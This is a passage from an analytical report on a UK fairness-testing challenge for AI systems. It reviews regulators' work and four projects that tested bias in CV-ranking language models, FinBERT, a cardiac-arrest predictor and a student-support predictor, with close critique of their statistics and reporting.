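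The ICO's main message was that compliance "starts at the design stage, not at the privacy notice". For example, it discussed with the Open University how to give tutors and administrators access only to the student data each group needs. It also stressed that developers should not avoid special category data that is essential to their purpose just because using it requires an additional condition. This advice addresses the mistaken belief, which the CDEI had encountered in 2020, that data protection law prevents organisations from testing for bias.

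One of the Challenge's objectives was to test how ways of reducing bias could comply with data protection and equality law. The results contain no new guidance and no formal ruling on whether any project complied with the law. They include a warning about reweighing but do not establish whether it is lawful.

### The regulators' later work

The ICO carried out its recruitment audits between August 2023 and May 2024, so they were almost over when the Challenge's projects began. It made 296 recommendations, and the companies accepted 97% in full and the rest in part. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that one supplier had not formally assessed its tool's accuracy and relied on it being "at least better than random". The audits did not cover generative AI, which Coefficient's project examined.

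For *Recruitment rewired* (2026), the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably relying on fully automated decisions without the safeguards the law requires. One used an automated chat to grade candidates green, amber or red. The ICO found no evidence that this employer regularly checked the grades for bias or tracked how often candidates graded red were offered a job.

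The findings on demographic data were more encouraging. The ICO reported in the chapter *Fairness, bias and discrimination* that most of the tools ended with optional demographic questions, and that employers used the answers to monitor for bias, not to make decisions. Some employers reviewed the results every month. All the employers had volunteered to take part, so they may be more careful than most, but their experience suggests that recruiters can ask for the data directly and have little need for proxies.

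In February 2026 both regulators gave evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, recorded in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). William Malcolm of the ICO said that sometimes "the more you minimise the data, the more bias you create". Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more data than they need, and Malcolm wanted the ICO to understand how this requirement can conflict with fairness. He added that the 2025 Act would let the ICO require companies to pay for independent technical reports on their systems.

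Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, said it lacked capacity more than powers. It can already demand the data behind a system that appears to discriminate. But its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. Neither witness mentioned the Challenge, whose results had come out two months earlier.

Stephenson thought the government should first fund the existing regulators properly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights went further in its final report in September, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling for an AI Bill and a new regulator.

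The ICO may still give developers more detailed answers. According to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026), it consulted on new guidance about automated decisions between March and May 2026, and regulations that took effect on 12 May require it to write a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising published on 13 November, describes the regulator's guidance on these subjects as forthcoming.

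## What the four funded projects did and found

Coefficient Systems and the Alan Turing Institute tested their systems mainly with synthetic data, meaning artificial records that stand in for real ones. King's College London used the records of real patients, and the Open University used those of real students.

| Team | System tested | Groups compared | Source of information about groups |
|---|---|---|---|
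| Coefficient Systems, with Bays Consulting | Nine language models that ranked CVs | Women and men; four ethnic groups | Names the team gave to synthetic CVs |
| Alan Turing Institute | FinBERT, which classifies the sentiment of financial text | Global North and Global South | Countries in synthetic statements and real news |
| King's College London | Foresight, which predicts patients' diagnoses | Patients with long and short records; women and men | Hospital records |
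| The Open University | OUAnalyse, which predicts which students need support | Students by gender and disability | Student records |

### Language models that rank CVs

Coefficient and Bays first reviewed the AI features in applicant tracking systems, the software employers use to manage job applications. These features mostly extract information from CVs or rank candidates. Many suppliers claimed to reduce human bias, but outsiders often could not inspect the algorithms. The team ran its own experiment on language models, so the results do not show how any commercial screening product behaves.

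The experiment had four steps, according to DSIT:

1. The team generated 1,268 names that suggested different demographic groups.
2. It chose four jobs: HR business partner, senior software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst.
3. A language model wrote eight nearly identical CVs for each job, which differed only in the name.
4. Each model under test ranked the eight CVs to find the best-qualified candidate, 200 times per job.

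A model that ignored names would rank each CV first about 25 times in 200. If one name came first 40 times and another 20 times, the disparate impact ratio would be 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

But chance alone can produce low ratios. If a model picked at random, the most popular of the eight CVs would typically come first about 32 times and the least popular about 18 times, a ratio of 0.56. Comparing all four women with all four men is more reliable because each group would come first about 100 times, and chance would push the ratio below 0.8 only about one time in ten. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes an audit with a similar problem. The ratio showed some disparities but was too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so the researchers changed the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts and measured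 how the models responded.

The models that Coefficient tested showed racial and gender bias, and the groups they favoured depended on the job. One model favoured Black candidates for the HR job and Asian candidates for the software job. It also tended to prefer women for the HR job and men for the software job, in line with stereotypes.

The team averaged the disparate impact ratios to compare models, but an average can hide that a model favours women for one job and men for another. For example, a model might put women first in 120 of 200 runs for one job and in 80 of 200 for another, with men first in the rest. Dividing the women's figure by the men's gives 1.5 and 0.67, which average 1.08, close to the 1 that indicates parity. Dividing the smaller figure by the larger gives 0.67 for both jobs, so the average still shows the disparity. DSIT does not report the ratios or how the team averaged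 them.

DSIT is also unclear about the size of the experiment. Besides the 1,268 names, it mentions 768 synthetic CVs, each with its own name, but eight CVs for each of four jobs make only 32. The figures would fit if the team used the same 32 CVs 24 times, with new names each time, and left 500 names unused, but DSIT does not say whether it did.

Language models can also favour a CV because of its place in the list. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) studied this effect alongside gender bias. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a think-tank report from January 2026, found that the order of candidates markedly affected the models' choices, while most models showed no significant ethnic difference in favourable decisions. Testers therefore need to shuffle the CVs between runs. DSIT does not say whether Coefficient did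 so.

*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that models that retrieve CVs for recruiters can react as much to small changes unrelated to demographics as to demographic ones. One way to check for this is to replace a white man's name with another white man's name. If the ranking changes as much as it does when the new name suggests a Black woman, the model is unstable and the test has not shown racial bias.

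A much larger experiment supports the general finding that names can affect a model's judgement. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes how five language models assessed about 361,000 fictitious CVs with randomly assigned experience, education and skills. The models favoured women and put Black men at a disadvantage. The models in both experiments are now at least 20 months old, so an employer would need to repeat the tests on the model it uses today.

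Coefficient and Bays turned their methods into Fairground, an open-source toolkit. A developer supplies a table of applicants that lists traits such as gender and race and shows who was successful. The toolkit calculates selection rates, the differences between them and disparate impact ratios, and marks which results are statistically significant. An employer that wants to check its treatment of real applicants still has to obtain their demographic data first. The toolkit offers the four-fifths rule as a feature for regulatory compliance, although the rule is not part of UK law. An early test version is on the Python Package Index as *fairground*, and the team plans to develop a commercial service from the toolkit.

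### FinBERT and the Global South

FinBERT labels financial text as positive, negative or neutral, and investors can use these labels to help decide where to put their money. The Alan Turing Institute's team was concerned that models like FinBERT might label news about the Global North more favourably, which could reduce investment in poorer countries. The team compared groups of countries, so it did not need demographic data about individuals.

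In the first stage, a language model generated thousands of openly biased statements about particular countries. The second stage used real news, where any bias would be harder to see. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) describes an Indian news dataset with 8,987 items in each of the three sentiment categories. The dataset came with no information about how well it represented different countries, so the team used name-recognition software to look for organisations, countries and currencies. The software found information about organisations or countries in 5,622 items.

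FinBERT showed no significant difference between North and South on statistical parity, equalised odds or equal opportunity. But it classified only 57% of the Indian news correctly. Its developers had reported 88% on their own data, and random guessing would have scored 33%.

The fall in accuracy could itself be a sign of unequal performance. If FinBERT misreads Indian financial news in general, comparing groups within an Indian dataset may not reveal the problem, because the errors affect both groups. But the two datasets may also differ in writing style and labelling, so the fall does not prove that country is the cause. A better test would compare news from several countries in the North and South, labelled by the same people to the same standard.

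The team also changed individual phrases to see what influenced the model. One article reported that new car registrations had fallen by 97%, with similar falls across Europe. FinBERT classified it as positive with 100% confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" made no difference, but deleting a sentence about 1.68 million expected registrations changed the label to negative. Moving an upbeat closing sentence about the car market to the start lowered the positive score to 0.75.

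DSIT warned that people could exploit these weaknesses, which are serious in a financial tool, to mislead investors. But Sabuncuoglu and colleagues concluded that the car example pointed to "a reliability issue rather than a fairness concern". The Turing result is therefore hard to reconcile with DSIT's statement that "all projects detected some level of bias", although the other three teams did report bias.

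The Turing result does not show that FinBERT is free of bias. In *Fair Finance*, a master's thesis at Lund University, Fröderberg (2025) varied only the geographical framing of headlines and found that FinBERT tended to score Eastern ones more positively, while another model, RoBERTa, favoured Western ones. These results could be compatible with the Turing's, because a small shift in a score often leaves the label unchanged and because Fröderberg compared East with West rather than North with South.

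*Towards a more efficient bias detection in financial language models* (Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis, 2026) tested a different model, also called FinBERT. The researchers altered words related to gender, race and physical characteristics in 16,969 financial sentences. The model's label changed in 0.58% of cases when they altered one trait and in 0.75% when they altered two. FinGPT, a larger model, changed its label about 6% of the time. The researchers counted every change as bias, whichever group it favoured. Some substitutions, such as replacing "CEO" with "Assistant", also changed the sentence's meaning, so the figures may overstate how often demographic words alone change the label.

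### Recording fairness tests with FAID

The Turing team built a documentation tool called FAID, short for Fair AI Development. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Proactive Monitoring of AI Fairness*, it keeps four logs:

- an experiment log for the fairness of the whole system
- a model log for performance, fairness metrics and any adjustments
- a data log for sources, processing and known biases
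- a risk log for possible harms and the steps taken to reduce them.

For example, a developer who tested FinBERT for equal opportunity would record the groups, the result and the threshold for concern. FAID can then copy this information into a model card, a standard document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. The team recorded the car article in its fairness data and flagged it as a risk for colleagues to consider.

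Sabuncuoglu and colleagues wanted these records to support an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a system meets a goal such as fairness. Developers divide the goal into narrower claims, such as "the training data includes news from the Global South", and attach evidence to each. A reviewer can then see which claims lack support. FAID does not specify the metrics or how large a gap is acceptable, and a developer can fill in every log for an unfair system. The authors demonstrated the method on their own FinBERT example, so they did not test whether it would change decisions at a bank.

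The team also published guidance for developers. *Design Patterns for Testing and Monitoring* recommends repeating tests at several checkpoints while developing a system's data and model, and *Fairness Reporting* explains how FAID reports can help teams share the results. In DSIT's findings, the team reported early uptake of its approaches. It has since archived the project's main code repository and no longer maintains it, but continues its work through a platform for building assurance cases.

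### What synthetic data can and cannot test

Synthetic data lets testers change one detail and keep everything else the same. In real applications, a name may correlate with a particular school or career history, so it is hard to tell which affected the outcome. If two CVs differ only in the name and the testers shuffle their order, a consistent difference in ranking must come from the name. An employer can run this test before it receives any applications, without asking anyone for their ethnicity.

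The test will miss many cases of indirect discrimination. A tool that ignores names but marks down career breaks will pass, even if it disadvantages the women who actually apply, because the test compares CVs with the same career history.

DSIT describes synthetic data as "eliminating the need to collect real-world demographic data for bias detection". This is true of name-swapping tests, but not of tests that measure how real groups fare. Before testers could create a synthetic population in which women have more career breaks, someone would have to measure the difference among real people.

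### Predicting cardiac arrest

King's College London had real patient data, and therefore a chance to study the unequal outcomes that name-swapping tests miss. Foresight is a generative model that learns from sequences of medical codes and predicts which codes will come next. Hospitals were piloting it to predict cardiac arrest among inpatients. The team analysed its performance on more than 10,000 patient records and reported three problems:

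- **Short records.** Foresight performed worse for patients with little documentation, including younger patients with few other conditions and people admitted as emergencies.
- **Neglected measurements.** It relied too heavily on codes for symptoms, diagnoses and procedures, and neglected laboratory results and vital signs.
- **Missing women.** Hospitals had identified cardiac arrest less often in women than they should have, so women were under-represented in the training data.

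The last problem also makes bias harder to measure. If a hospital failed to record a woman's cardiac arrest, a tester would count the model's failure to predict it as correct, and equal opportunity would look better than it was.

The team responded with a new design called METHOD. Foresight is a transformer, a type of neural network that uses attention to weigh how relevant each entry in a record is to the others. METHOD adds sliding-window attention, which compares each entry only with those near it, and adapts the size of the window. This can stop a long medical history from outweighing recent changes.

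METHOD also uses skip connections inspired by U-Net, a network originally designed for medical images. Such a network condenses its input in stages and then expands it again, which can lose details. Skip connections carry information directly from early stages to later ones, so a detail such as an unusual blood pressure reading is more likely to be preserved. The team found that, with both changes, the model performed consistently across records of different lengths and remained accurate for patients with limited histories.

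To address the bias against women, the team converted clinical guidelines into a knowledge graph, which represents facts as links between items. For example, a graph might link very low blood pressure to a higher risk of cardiac arrest. The team designed a way for the graph and the neural network to exchange information. A guideline that treats a reading as dangerous can apply equally to women and men, even if the hospital's past records understate the risk to women. Such a guideline helps less if staff measure women's vital signs less often.

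At an evaluation workshop, clinicians agreed with the improved model in about 90% of test cases. This does not show whether the model treats women and men equally. For example, if the clinicians agreed with the model about 78 of 80 men and 12 of 20 women, the overall rate would be 90%, but the rate would be 97.5% for men and 60% for women. Clinicians may also share the bias that led hospitals to miss cardiac arrests in women, so they could agree with a wrong prediction.

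DSIT does not give error rates for women and men before and after the changes. It also does not say how many women in the sample had a cardiac arrest, a number that limits how precisely the sexes can be compared. It attributes the 90% figure to the improved model in one passage and to Foresight in another. The ICO praised the team for making better use of the data it had instead of collecting more. The reported results support that approach for the short records, but no published evidence shows that the guidelines reduced the gap between women and men.

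### Predicting which students need support

The Open University studied OUAnalyse, a system already in everyday use that supports more than 200,000 students by predicting who may be struggling and alerting their tutors. A student the system misses may not get help in time, and a false alert takes up a tutor's attention. The team considered how serious each error was and looked at the awarding gap, the tendency of students from under-represented groups to receive worse results, before choosing two metrics, equal opportunity and statistical parity difference.

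As in recruitment, these metrics can conflict when the underlying rates differ. If a larger share of disabled students need support, equal alert rates would mean missing some who need help or sending unnecessary alerts about other students.

The team found gender and disability bias that varied between modules. DSIT does not report how large the gaps were or which students they disadvantaged. Some of the variation may be chance, especially in modules with few disabled students. The team recommended continuous monitoring because fairness can vary over time and between groups of students. Results from several years would also help separate lasting bias from chance.

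Tutors can add or remove bias when they decide how to respond to an alert. In focus groups, they generally said that they trusted the system, but that their training and professional judgement discouraged them from following it uncritically. People do not always describe their own behaviour accurately, so the university could check by comparing how often tutors contact disabled and non-disabled students after similar alerts.

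The team also worked with students to design and pilot a dashboard that showed them the system's predictions about them. Students valued the information about their study patterns but needed clear recommendations about what to do next. The team argued that giving both tutors and students access protects against bias, because a student can seek help even if a tutor does not act. But a student whom the system wrongly classes as safe may be reassured and not ask for help.

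Showing students a prediction does not make it more accurate, although DSIT presents the dashboard as a way of making the system fairer. The ICO went further, saying the project had demonstrated that including special category data can improve learning outcomes for students with several disadvantages. The published findings contain no comparison of students' results to support this. To show it, the university would need to compare the progress of similar students with and without the dashboard, and report the results separately by gender and disability.
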